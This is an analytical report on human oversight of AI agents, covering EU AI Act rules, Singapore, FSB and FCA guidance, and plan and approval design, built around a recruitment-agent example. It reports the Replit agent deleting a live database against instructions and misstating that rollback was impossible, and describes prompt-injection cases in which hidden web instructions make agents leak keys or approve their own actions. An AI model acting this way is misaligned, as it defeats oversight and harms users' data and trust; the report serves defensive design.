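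Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly. The recruiter can't interpret a score of 61 unless she knows whether it is the percentage of job criteria met or a prediction of success in the job. It is also unclear whether an agent's actions count as outputs, and Netskope criticises the Commission for never having given an opinion on this. If they don't, the recruiter's right to interpretable output covers the ranking but perhaps not the letters.

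The same doubt affects the next power, which is to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The words "particular situation" suggest that the recruiter must be able to override the agent's decision on one applicant while keeping its decisions on the other 399. Since she can't take back a letter, the provider has to let her override the decision before the agent sends it. An approval point would do this, and so might a queue that holds each letter for two days so that she can remove it.

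Finally, the overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". A machine tool is usually safe once it stops, but an agent stopped halfway through sending its letters may leave 180 applicants rejected and another 180 marked "rejected" in the database without a letter. The provider has to work out in advance which state is safe for these applicants and make sure that stopping the agent also stops its sub-agents.

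### The employer's duties and the logs

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support. These requirements are fairly close to the conditions Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer. Competence and training help the recruiter understand what she sees, authority lets her change it, and support could reasonably include enough time. If her manager expects 400 decisions by the end of the day, she has little real authority, even if her job description includes it. The employer may organise its staff as it likes, as long as it carries out the measures the provider specifies.

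The employer must also monitor the agent. If the employer has reason to think that the agent may present a risk, as the Act defines it, even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. One missed licence probably wouldn't trigger this duty, but a tendency to reject people whose CVs have an unusual layout might. A recruiter who approves letters one at a time may never notice such a tendency, so somebody has to look across many cases.

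The deployer must also tell applicants that they are subject to a high-risk AI system, even when it only assists in the decision, so the duty still applies if a recruiter signs off on the result.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime, including those relevant to spotting risks and monitoring its operation. The deployer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The Act prescribes minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd against a database. The recruitment agent's provider must therefore decide whether an entry reading "licence: none found" is enough, or whether the log should also store the lines of the CV that the agent read. An investigator would find the mistake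 much faster with those lines.

### Whether more autonomy means more oversight

Article 14 requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". This phrase matters a great deal for agents, and it has two plausible readings.

On the stricter reading, more autonomy calls for more oversight. The grammar supports this, because the Act lists autonomy alongside risk as something oversight measures must be commensurate with, and measures commensurate with risk must clearly increase as risk does. The drafters of the technical standards also seem to see autonomy as a source of risk. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft standard on risk management requires providers to consider autonomy when they identify a system's risk-related characteristics.

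If "more oversight" means more approvals, this reading would in effect forbid the autonomous agents that the rule regulates. An agent has hardly any autonomy left if the recruiter must approve all 2,000 of its actions. The legislators don't seem to have intended this, since their definition of an AI system allows for varying levels of autonomy and Article 14 sets no maximum.

On the more permissive reading, a more autonomous system may have a different kind of oversight, in which limits, monitoring and intervention replace step-by-step consent. The stop button is good evidence for this reading. It would be nearly useless on a system that waited for consent at every step, so the drafters must have had in mind systems that keep running until somebody intervenes. A provider could abuse this reading by citing the agent's autonomy as a reason for less oversight. That argument fails because the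 same phrase ties the measures to risk, and wrongly rejecting an applicant does no less harm when the recruiter is absent.

The two readings are compatible if autonomy affects the form of oversight and risk determines how much protection it must provide. Suppose the recruiter moves from approver to observer. As an approver, she could catch an error in an individual case before the letter went out. Other measures would now have to catch it, perhaps tests with altered CVs before the run and an automatic hold on rejections near the cut-off. The employer would have to show that these measures prevent about as many wrongful rejections as she did. But she may not have prevented many, and then matching her record wouldn't prove that either arrangement was adequate. Article 14 doesn't apply yet, so no court has enforced either reading.

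### The two people in Article 14(5)

Paragraph 5 of Article 14 is the only one that expressly requires human approval before an action. It applies to remote biometric identification, where the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people, each with the necessary skills, training and authority, have separately checked and confirmed it.

This suggests that the Act does not generally require a person to approve every action. If it did, the legislators could have just added a second person's approval in biometric cases, but they set out the whole procedure, including the ban on acting before the result is verified. Article 12 similarly requires only these systems' logs to be able to identify the people who verified a result. Article 26 also forbids law enforcement authorities from taking decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of "post-remote" biometric identification,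 which searches recorded material. Apparently the legislators stated the need for a human decision where they wanted one. The two-person check doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

The argument is limited because the rule for biometric identification may be special only in requiring a second person. Paragraph 5 would then be weak evidence about whether other systems need one person's approval. The paragraph also applies "in addition" to the commensurate measures, which can include approval. Even a provider that accepts the argument may therefore have to build in an approval point for a particular risky action, such as sending the 360 rejection letters. Article 22 of the GDPR may separately require human intervention, regardless of what Article 14 allows.

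### Missing standards and drifting agents

Providers would normally use harmonised standards to settle such questions, because a system that follows one is presumed to conform with the requirements that standard covers. The draft standard prEN 18229-1 deals with logging, transparency and human oversight. In May 2026, Data Protection Report listed three drafts that had reached public enquiry, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, while most of the others were still in preparation. The oversight draft was not among the three. Nannini and colleagues report that the standards bodies aim to finish in the last quarter of 2026, and cite the think tank The Future Society, which expects that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

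The Commission's guidance is also incomplete. It plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, which would have to cover Article 14. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission extended the consultation on the classification guidelines to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year, but none seems to have appeared by late November. Advice specifically on agents may take longer. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Act Advisory Forum discussed agents on 16 November only as one possible topic for future work.

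Nannini and colleagues tried to work out what agent providers must do, reasoning mainly from the Act's own requirements because most of the draft standards were confidential. They conclude that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently satisfy the Act. Drift means that an agent's behaviour changes while it is in use. For example, the recruitment agent might remember which candidates the recruiter moved up the list and begin to favour similar people. The provider tested the agent without those memories, and the recruiter was trained to expect its earlier behaviour. If nobody can trace the change, she can hardly understand the agent's limitations as Article 14 requires. Nannini and colleagues also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding certain results, may produce agents that evade oversight.

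Their conclusion applies only to changes that nobody can trace. An employer might avoid the problem by clearing the agent's memory after each batch, or by keeping a record of what the agent stored and retesting the agent. Nannini and colleagues consider a provider's basic task to be making a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. For the recruitment agent, this would include the 400 applicants and the database and email accounts the agent can use.

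## Rules and guidance that say when an agent must ask a person

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not specify which of the recruitment agent's 2,000 actions, if any, must wait for the recruiter's consent. Several public bodies have tried to answer that question in texts that deal with agents directly. Most of these texts are guidance without legal force of their own. The exception is the European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, which would bind companies throughout the EU.

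### Singapore's list of approval points

The most detailed list of when an agent needs a person's approval is in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced the framework in January in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describing it as guidance for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. A company therefore doesn't break the law just by ignoring it. IMDA published an expanded version in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

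IMDA recommends that agents get human approval in four cases. The first is high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making final decisions in fields like healthcare or law, and anything that may create liability. The second is irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. The third is unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's task or picking a delivery route twice as long as the median. The fourth is any trigger that users choose to add, such as purchases above a certain amount.

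Under a strict reading of this list, the recruitment agent would need approval for each letter, because it is a communication, and for each change of an applicant's status to "rejected", because that probably counts as editing sensitive data. With 400 applicants, that makes 800 approvals, or almost 27 hours of work at two minutes each. It is unclear from the list whether one approval could cover a whole batch of letters. IMDA accepts that continuous oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale, and its own examples are looser than the list. In one, an agent needs approval only for payments above a set amount, although the list counts payments of any size as irreversible. Companies therefore have considerable room to decide which actions are significant enough to need approval.

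Two of the framework's case studies show how companies have used that freedom. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy may read files without asking but needs approval to edit them, and the approval lasts only for the session. Approval to run a command can be permanent for a project, so the agent asks mainly about new commands. This creates a loophole, because a harmful command can resemble an approved one. CodeBuddy can ask again in such cases, for example when a command downloads a page of documentation, as the developer has already allowed, but also writes an unexpected file.

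The other company, X0PA, sells AI agents for recruitment. It has a person approve the shortlist and the final selection, and teaches recruiters that the agents may misread unusual careers. In the example of the 400 applicants, a person would approve the ranking, well before the letters are sent. On the broad reading of SCHUFA, the legal decision happens at the ranking, so X0PA's choice seems better than asking the recruiter to release letters one by one. But the case study has no figures on how often recruiters disagree with the agents, so it can't show that the approvals make a difference.

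IMDA also advises that an approval request be short and clear, without long logs or raw data, and include useful extras such as the risk of the action or a confidence score. For a complicated plan, letting the person edit it may be better than offering only "approve" and "reject". For a high-risk action, the company can make the person write a justification first.

Short requests can hide the agent's mistakes, though. A request to reject the applicant with the overlooked forklift licence might read "rank 212, no licence found, confidence 94%". That is easy to digest, but it repeats the agent's mistake, and the confidence figure makes it look reliable. A recruiter could discover the mistake only by opening the CV, which a digestible request leaves out. A link to the relevant lines of the CV would help if the agent misread them, but less if it missed them altogether.

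### Signs that a reviewer isn't looking

The Singapore framework has the most concrete advice on rubber-stamping of all the instruments. IMDA recommends that companies regularly audit their human overseers and track how often they reject or modify the agent's actions (the override rate) and how long they take (the response time). A low override rate may mean that they approve everything, and a short response time may indicate automation bias or fatigue. The May version of the framework added both measures.

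A low override rate, like a high agreement rate, may only mean that the agent makes good decisions. Very short response times are stronger evidence that the reviewer isn't checking the agent's work. If the recruiter approves 400 letters in 20 minutes, she has spent an average of three seconds on each, which is too short to read a CV. But a slow response doesn't prove that she read the CV, because she may have been doing something else.

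IMDA also suggests looking for "outlier" reviewers, whose decisions differ from their colleagues'. This would find a careless recruiter in a careful team, but if everybody else approves without looking, it would flag the one person who reads the files. A company would therefore need to check what the outlier does differently before correcting her. IMDA also says reviewers should have the expertise to evaluate what the agent does, which people may lack if, for example, they have an agent write code and can't judge whether it is robust. It adds that the reasoning an agent displays may not faithfully explain its actions, so a reviewer who reads only that reasoning may misjudge what the agent did.

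IMDA recommends that the system deny an action by default when nobody can answer the agent's request, or when the agent attempts something new for which the company has no approval policy. This works well for the rejection letters, which can wait. It is less clearly right for an agent that blocks suspicious payments at a bank, because denying its request to block a payment lets the payment through. The company would have to decide in advance whether blocking the payment or letting it through is more cautious.

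### Triggers that financial firms set for themselves

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, published its final guidance on AI on 15 October 2026. The consultation draft, FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), carries a notice that the board's activities are not binding and create no legal rights or obligations. The practices are for banks and other financial institutions, and national supervisors may adopt them in their own rules. The workstream's leader is a deputy managing director of one such supervisor, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, as the FSB (2026) noted when it opened the consultation.

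The FSB's final text is firmer about agents than the draft. According to the broadcaster CNA, the FSB now considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) adds that the intensity of oversight should depend on how material and risky the use is, and on the system's autonomy, complexity and explainability. The FSB mostly tells firms to write their own list of triggers, whereas IMDA provides one. The June draft did mention a specific trigger, requiring human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a threshold, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

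The FSB also dropped the draft's advice to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees". It instead advises firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This matters for approval because if firms can't count on an agent to know when to ask, they have to specify the occasions themselves. Managers give new employees a spending limit and otherwise rely on them to notice when something is odd and ask. If a clerk's instructions meant rejecting every applicant without a forklift licence for an office job, he would probably check, but an agent might carry them out because nothing in its goal marks the result as absurd.

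These specifications can also go out of date. The final report warns that an agent's actions and capabilities may change over time, especially when it receives new tools or prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). For example, a trigger for payments above €10,000 does not cover changes to suppliers' bank details, which the agent may later become able to make. A careful firm would therefore review its triggers whenever it gives the agent a new tool.

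Press reports of the final guidance contain little about reviewers who approve without checking. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes the June draft's recommendations as shaped by the limits of human review at scale. As the headline indicates, part of the remedy is to have AI systems monitor other AI systems. This may reduce the load on tired reviewers, but somebody still has to decide which of the monitor's alerts reach a person.

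The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, published *AI in financial services* on 19 October 2026. It collects examples of good and poor practice from the FCA's work and makes no new rules, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. The FCA expects firms to apply existing rules, including the Consumer Duty, which makes them responsible for the outcomes their customers get. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), the examples cover tools that a firm builds, buys, gets embedded in other software or gives to staff to support their decisions, and they are illustrative and non-exhaustive. A firm can therefore depart from an example without penalty, but the FCA may still act if the result breaches a rule.

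The FCA expects firms to have escalation triggers, but it has published no general list of actions that an agent must submit for approval. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes an FCA example that comes close to a trigger, in which a firm kept a live list of signs of vulnerability and its chatbot used the list to flag customers who might need a human adviser. Here the customer's condition triggers human involvement. The same answer about a missed loan payment may be harmless to one customer and dangerous to another, and a rule based only on the type of action would treat both customers alike.

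A trigger also needs someone responsible for responding to it. National Law Review reports that some firms deployed AI tools before settling who was responsible, and had no clear route for escalating risks when they emerged. The FCA considers it good practice to maintain meaningful oversight rather than treat it as a box-ticking exercise. That describes the problem of rubber-stamping but gives firms no way to measure it, unlike the override rates and response times in Singapore. The FCA may give more specific guidance in its planned framework for agentic finance, which will cover agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution.

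### Approval that an agent can outgrow

Experts from 13 countries reached a broader consensus on AI safety after a conference in Singapore in May 2026. The consensus has more than 100 contributors, including AI companies, government institutes and universities. A companion scientific report sets out ten non-binding principles for managing the risks of agents.

The tenth principle, on human oversight, calls for human decisions at defined points, depending on the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, because people can't approve every action in a long chain. Besides requiring approval, companies can have people monitor the agent, review its actions in batches or use AI to help them oversee it. They may relax the approval requirements if an agent proves reliable. Developers should base this on data about the agent's performance, while the organisations that use agents choose the mix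 of methods for their own setting.

Under this principle, the recruiter might approve every letter in the first batch, only borderline rejections in the second, and none in the fifth. IMDA's list doesn't reduce approval over time, because a letter is as irreversible in the fifth batch as in the first. The two approaches are compatible if a good record justifies less approval for routine letters but never removes it for the worst cases. The FSB's warning about new tools and prompts further limits how much a good record can justify, because the agent earned that record before the changes.

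The report also acknowledges approval fatigue. Anthropic and Perplexity both told the US standards institute NIST in 2026 that people who see many confirmation prompts start approving them without scrutiny. The report treats this as a reason to ask less often and about more important things. But an agent will appear reliable if inattentive reviewers miss its mistakes, so any decision to stop asking has to rest on performance data from somewhere other than the approvals.

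Chinese guidance is more specific about stopping agents than about when they should ask a person. The AI safety framework of China's cybersecurity standards committee calls for circuit breakers and a one-click control for highly autonomous operations. A group of major Chinese developers has also promised to alert users to critical operations as they happen, which is weaker than requiring approval because the agent doesn't wait for an answer.

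### The Digital Fairness Act and the shopping agent

The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text, which would apply 12 months after it enters into force. According to the law firm William Fry's analysis, *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the most important provision for companies that build or use AI is Article 26, which covers software that makes contracts on a consumer's behalf.

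Article 3 defines an "automated system" as software that can take actions and make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding contracts, without the need for human intervention. The recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, confirm that an AI system with this ability is included even if a human oversees it, so a provider couldn't avoid the rules by adding a confirmation button. Article 26 would bind traders that make such systems available to consumers, whether a retailer with its own shopping assistant or an independent company whose agent buys from many shops. The article excludes financial services, so its confirmation rules would not apply to an agent that chooses a loan or an investment, even though these usually involve more money than supermarket purchases.

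When consumers first use the agent, they would have to choose expressly whether to confirm every contract, only contracts that meet criteria they set, such as a price limit, or none. They could change this setting at any time. If they chose confirmation, the agent would have to show them key information about the contract before they commit. According to the recitals, people who let an agent buy without confirmation would keep their consumer rights.

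Suppose a woman tells her agent to keep the kitchen stocked and to ask her about anything over €50. It finds coffee for €12. If she pays for the agent by subscription and its provider has no ties to the shop, the agent may order the coffee without asking. But if the provider receives any payment for proposing the contract, or has any conflict of interest with the merchant, Article 26(4)(b) requires the agent to disclose this and ask her to confirm the order. Even a commission of a few cents triggers this requirement, whatever setting she chose.

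Unlike the other triggers, this one doesn't depend on how much harm the action could do. The coffee costs €12 whether or not the agent's provider profits from the sale, but the rule addresses the worry that the agent may have picked it because of that profit. William Fry compares the rule to a human agent's duty of loyalty, and expects it to let agents funded by subscriptions act alone, while those funded by commissions or sponsored placements would have to stop and ask. Providers would then have a commercial reason to avoid conflicts of interest, which may matter more than any single confirmation.

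The rule could also lead to many confirmations. The recitals give a merchant's preference for its own products as an example of a conflict of interest. If that covers a retailer's own assistant, as William Fry thinks it may, a supermarket's agent would have to ask every time it reordered the supermarket's coffee, while an independent agent could buy the same coffee there without asking. A shopper asked to confirm every packet will soon tap "yes" without reading the disclosure. None of the provisions that William Fry describes would detect this, though the proposal's ban on deceptive or manipulative interfaces might stop a provider from hiding the disclosure.

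Confirmation may matter most when somebody has deceived the agent. A shop could hide instructions on a product page telling any shopping agent to choose the most expensive version. A woman buying coffee could notice the €40 price if she confirms each purchase. If she had switched confirmation off, or let the agent spend up to €50 without asking, she would find out when the coffee arrived. The proposal bans interfaces that manipulate consumers but doesn't mention manipulating their agents, so it is unclear whether it would make hiding such instructions illegal. National contract law would determine who bears the loss when an agent misreads an instruction, so the answer could differ between the 27 member states.

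Article 26 would have much stronger enforcement than the guidance. A breach would automatically count as an unfair commercial practice. If the Commission investigated a widespread cross-border case itself, it could fine the company up to 6% of its yearly global turnover, according to William Fry.

### Where the triggers differ

The table compares the instruments by what would cause an agent to ask, or a firm to increase oversight.

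| | IMDA | Experts' principle | FSB | FCA | Digital Fairness Act proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Guidance | Scientific consensus | Non-binding | Illustrates binding rules | None yet; binding if adopted |
| Irreversibility | Approval point | More oversight | Firm decides | Firm decides | Consumer decides |
| Value | User may set a limit | Part of risk | Threshold in the June draft | Firm decides | Consumer may set a price limit |
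| Sensitivity | Approval before editing sensitive data | More oversight | Part of risk | Firm decides | Consumer decides |
| Effect on others | High-stakes decisions, possible liability | Part of risk | Part of risk | Example: signs of vulnerability | No separate trigger |
| Uncertainty | Unusual behaviour | Agent can flag its doubts | More oversight of complex or opaque systems | Firm decides | No separate trigger |
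| Conflict of interest | Not listed | Not listed | Firm decides | Firm decides | Always disclose and confirm |

The sharpest disagreement is over whether users can switch approval off. In Singapore, users can add their own triggers to those the organisation has set. Under the EU proposal, a consumer whose agent has no conflict of interest can reduce the number of confirmations to zero, even for payments, which IMDA counts as irreversible. This is partly because EU consumers can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days, so a payment for coffee is easier to undo than a rejection letter. The shopper also mostly risks her own money, whereas a recruiter who switched off approval would be taking a risk for 400 applicants who had no say in the setting.

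They also differ on whether an agent's past record should count. The experts' principle would let a reliable agent ask less often, while the consumer rule would require a shopping agent paid by commission to ask however well it had chosen in the past. This makes sense if the first guards against mistakes and the second against conflicts of interest. A long record can show that an agent rarely makes mistakes, but a consumer can't easily tell from a series of acceptable purchases whether commissions influenced them. Recruitment agents can have the same conflict, for instance if a job board sells the agent that ranks candidates and also takes money to promote some of them. The consumer rule wouldn't protect an employer in that position, and IMDA's list doesn't include conflicts of interest.

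Uncertainty is the hardest trigger to use because someone has to notice the doubt. When the agent overlooks the forklift licence at step 50, it is reading a file, which is cheap, reversible and normal. If the agent is also confident, none of the triggers in the table applies. The first to apply would be irreversibility, when the agent is about to send the rejection letter.

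## Limits and plans approved before the agent starts

The recruiter's first chance to prevent a wrongful rejection comes before the agent opens any CVs, when one decision can cover all 2,000 later actions. That decision consists of a permission scope, which limits what the agent can do, and a plan, which sets out the steps it will follow. A personnel director or an IT department would probably set the scope once for many runs, while the recruiter approves a plan for each batch of applicants.

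### Setting the permission scope

Whoever sets an agent's scope first works out which actions the job needs and gives the agent tools for only those actions. They then limit the data each tool can reach, for example to the 400 applications for this job instead of the whole personnel database. Caps on spending, running time and the number of actions limit the damage if a run goes wrong in a way nobody predicted. The agent can also work on a copy of the database, so a person can inspect its changes before anyone applies them to the real one.

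The design of each tool also limits what the agent can do. If an employer lets the agent control the recruiter's mailbox, the agent can write anything to anyone. The employer could instead provide a tool that accepts only an applicant's number and a choice between two fixed letters. Zhu and Cai point out that a service can check a call like this, which names an operation and its inputs, more easily than the same operation carried out by clicking through a screen. But structured commands aren't always safer. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, note that one typed command can have much wider effects than a click, although a click can also confirm a deletion.

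Chen and colleagues also distinguish when a failure becomes visible from when somebody made it possible. If the agent deletes 400 records, the recruiter sees the failure during the run, but the cause may be a database account that the IT department set up with deletion rights months earlier. Zhu and Cai recommend widening an agent's scope only as far as the evidence supports, including evidence that people can detect its failures and recover from them. An employer might start with an agent that only ranks applicants, then add the letter tool after several good batches.

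### Limits in software and limits in words

An employer can make it impossible for an agent to delete records by giving it an account without deletion rights. Writing "never delete records" in the agent's instructions may look the same on an approval form, but it only works if the model follows the instruction.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze" and despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. Most of the details come from Lemkin's own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

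The freeze was evidently only an instruction. According to SaaStr, users had no planning-only mode, so every conversation with the agent took place in an environment where it could destroy things. A more forceful instruction wouldn't have removed that ability. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't roll back the deletion, but he recovered the data himself, and The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature. People who set an agent's scope therefore shouldn't rely on its own account of its limits or backups.

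Replit responded by separating the database used for development from the live one. According to Replit's *Production databases*, the agent can't modify the live database directly and can read it only through a read-only copy. The agent can still change it indirectly, because when a user publishes an app, changes the agent made to the structure of the development database, such as removing a column, carry over to the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy and waits for approval before applying them. The user still has to understand what she is approving, because if she renames a table and doesn't confirm the rename at publication, she loses the data in it.

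Some experimental evidence also supports limits in software. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) tested a Microsoft research prototype in 24 adversarial scenarios, including web pages with hidden instructions for the agent. By default, the agent ran in an isolated environment, used a browser without the user's passwords and needed approval for risky actions. None of the attacks worked. When the team switched the protections off, hidden instructions could make the agent leak private keys and log in to its own control page to approve its own actions. An approval screen is therefore only useful if the agent can't operate it. The test was small and Microsoft ran it on its own product, so it is weak evidence of how the protections would fare against a determined attacker.

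### How plan approval works

Magentic-UI also requires the user to approve a plan. The agent asks a question if the user's request is unclear, then drafts a list of steps, each with a title, details and the sub-agent that will carry it out. The user can rewrite the steps or comment on them, and the agent redrafts the plan in response. No step runs until the user presses "Accept". The software then keeps track of the current step and passes it to the right sub-agent. If the plan stops working, the main agent has to draft a new one and get the user's approval again.

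The steps are written in ordinary language. Mozannar and colleagues thought a plan written as a program would be more flexible but harder for users to understand. However, a model has to interpret each ordinary-language step, so accepting a plan constrains the agent much less firmly than removing one of its tools does.

### What studies of plan approval found

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking a flight, in a simulated environment. The agent's plans for three of the tasks had flaws. One group could edit the plans, another could step in while the agent carried them out, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

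In the two groups that couldn't edit plans, between 79% and 97% of participants trusted each flawed plan. Letting participants edit the plans didn't significantly improve their judgement of them. These figures partly exaggerate the problem, because the study counted trust in any flawed plan as a mistake. With the flawed plan for paying a credit card bill, the agent still got the right result in more than 70% of the unedited runs.

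The currency task is better evidence. The tutorial had explained that the agent could carry out only one action per step, but the task's plan put two transactions into one step. Every run of the unedited plan failed, yet 80% of one group and 89% of the other trusted it. Editing the plan raised the success rate to only 10–13%.

Editing also made good plans worse. He and colleagues rated the three correct plans 5 out of 5, but after participants edited them, the plans averaged between 4.3 and 4.8. On the task of setting an alarm, the groups that did not edit the plan succeeded 95% and 89% of the time, compared with 75% and 82% for the groups that could edit it. Across all six tasks, success ranged from 47% for people who could only edit to 56% for those who could both edit and step in. The differences were not statistically significant. People who could edit also found the work more demanding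 and frustrating, and had less confidence in the plan.

Even with a top-rated plan, the agent got the task wrong in 235 of 717 cases, usually because it filled in the wrong details or failed to produce a valid action. For example, the plan for a trip to Japan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Human intervention during the run raised success on this task from at most 6% to more than 20%. He and colleagues conclude that involvement during the run helps more consistently than involvement in planning.

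The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very dated. The participants were online workers who earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. A recruiter has more at stake and knows the job, so she might notice a missing criterion more easily than the participants noticed a badly divided step. Better models should also write fewer flawed plans, but then people will have fewer plans to improve and more chances to make a good plan worse by editing it.

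Magentic-UI's results look more favourable, but they don't isolate the effect of plan approval. On 162 questions from GAIA, a test for general AI assistants, the agent succeeded 30.3% of the time alone, 42.6% with a simulated user that was a stronger AI model, and 51.9% with one that had extra information about each task. Both simulated users also answered questions during the run and supplied the final answer when the agent had none. The better-informed one supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. Mozannar and colleagues call the results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in at any time. That seems too optimistic, since the people in the other study sometimes damaged good plans.

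The team also watched 12 real people use the system for an hour each. They often edited plans to add personal preferences, and many found it easy to state what they wanted. Together, the two studies suggest that plan approval is better for telling the agent what the user wants than for finding technical faults.

### A scope and plan for the recruiter

The recruitment task is easier to approve as two runs, with the first ending once the agent has ranked the applicants. This scope and plan are for filling a warehouse job that requires a forklift licence.

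| | Run 1: ranking | Run 2: letters |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Read a CV; write to a results sheet | Send one of two fixed letters; update an applicant's status |
| Data | Read-only copy of this job's 400 applications | The recruiter's signed lists, with contact details |
| Money | €40 for computing; no payments | €10 for computing; no payments |
| Time and volume | 3 hours; 1,500 tool calls | 1 hour; one letter per applicant; at most 40 invitations |
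| No access to | Email, the web, other personnel files | CVs, the web, other personnel files |

1. Read each CV and record the forklift licence, years of warehouse work and availability for night shifts. Copy the line that supports each entry.
2. If there seems to be no licence, search the CV for the word "forklift", then put the applicant on a separate list for the recruiter.
3. Give everyone else 10 points for each year of warehouse work, up to five years, and 20 points for night shifts.
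4. Deliver the ranking and the separate list, then stop.
5. If a file won't open, list it and move on. Don't try another tool.
6. In the second run, send each applicant the letter for the signed list they are on and update their status.

The recruiter can read this in about two minutes and spend the other three judging it. She might notice that night shifts count for as much as two years' experience, which could disadvantage parents of young children. Whether to keep that weighting depends on what the employer values, and she can decide without understanding the software.

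The IT department can enforce everything in the table, and an ordinary program can calculate the points. Because the agent has no email tool in the first run, it can't reject anybody before the recruiter has the ranking. But no permission can ensure that the agent reads the CVs correctly. The second step would probably catch the licence that the agent overlooked in the seventeenth application, but only because somebody anticipated that kind of error.

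### Where approval in advance fails

Some plans are too vague to judge. If the agent proposes to "review the applications and select the best candidates", the recruiter has nothing to disagree with. Participants in the Magentic-UI study complained about wordy plans that packed several ideas into one step, and the developers often found the agent doing more in a step than its description implied. Adding detail helps, but people soon have too many steps to review. The recruitment plan can be short and specific because it describes a procedure once and the agent repeats it 400 times. An agent looking for a new supplier repeats far fewer steps, so its plan is likely to be long or vague.

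Even a specific plan can stop fitting the situation. Chen and colleagues observe that a request for permission may appear only after the agent has made its plan, and that the agent may learn the state of a tool only by using it. Suppose 60 of the CVs turn out to be scanned images. If the agent keeps to the plan, it lists them for the recruiter, who needs ten hours to read them at ten minutes each. If it may improvise, it might upload them to a text-recognition website, which would give the applicants' personal data to an outside company. The scope prevents the upload by denying access to the web.

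The agent could instead ask the recruiter to approve every change of plan, but some Magentic-UI users found it excessive to approve a new plan they had just asked for. The prototype also lets sub-agents change their approach within a step without asking. The user therefore approves only the changes that the software treats as a new plan, and somebody has to notice the other changes while the agent works.

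Permissions that look harmless separately can also be dangerous together. An agent that can read CVs and open web pages can leak an applicant's data without email, by putting the data into the address of a page it requests. Similarly, a limit of €100 per payment still allows 50 payments of €100. A careful approver would have to consider what the tools allow in combination. That work grows quickly, since five tools make 10 pairs and 20 tools make 190, so there is good reason to keep scopes small.

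Sub-agents can make a scope looser than it looks. If the main agent splits the first run among ten sub-agents, each needs only 40 CVs, but the simplest way to set them up is to give them all the main agent's login. Hidden instructions in one CV could then expose all 400 applications instead of 40. If the €40 spending cap applies to each agent separately, the 11 agents could also spend €440 in total. To address both problems, the table needs another row that limits each sub-agent to its own 40 files and applies the caps to all the agents together.

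## Approving single actions while the agent works

A plan covers only the actions that somebody expected. At an approval point, the recruiter decides whether to send a particular letter to a particular applicant, but the agent has to stop and she has to pay attention. Most of the agent's 2,000 actions don't justify the interruption, so the company has to work out which ones do.

### How an approval point works

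An approval point comes after the model writes a tool call and before the harness carries it out. Suppose the model writes a call that would send applicant 212 a rejection letter. Such calls need consent, so the harness holds the call and saves the state of the run. It shows the recruiter the letter and whatever she needs to judge it, such as the applicant's score and CV. She approves, changes or refuses the call. The harness records her decision, the time and what was on her screen, then either carries out the call or passes her refusal to the model. The run resumes from the saved state.

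*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical overview, describes agents that pause, notify a person by email or Slack and resume once she approves, so she doesn't have to wait at her desk. Her corrections go into the model's context, so they can also change later steps. If she stops the letter because the CV mentions a forklift licence, the agent might search the other CVs again.

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes that developers declare these checkpoints in a specification of the whole application and that the software running it enforce them, so that enforcement doesn't depend on the agent's self-restraint. The Replit deletion showed that telling the agent to ask first isn't enough.

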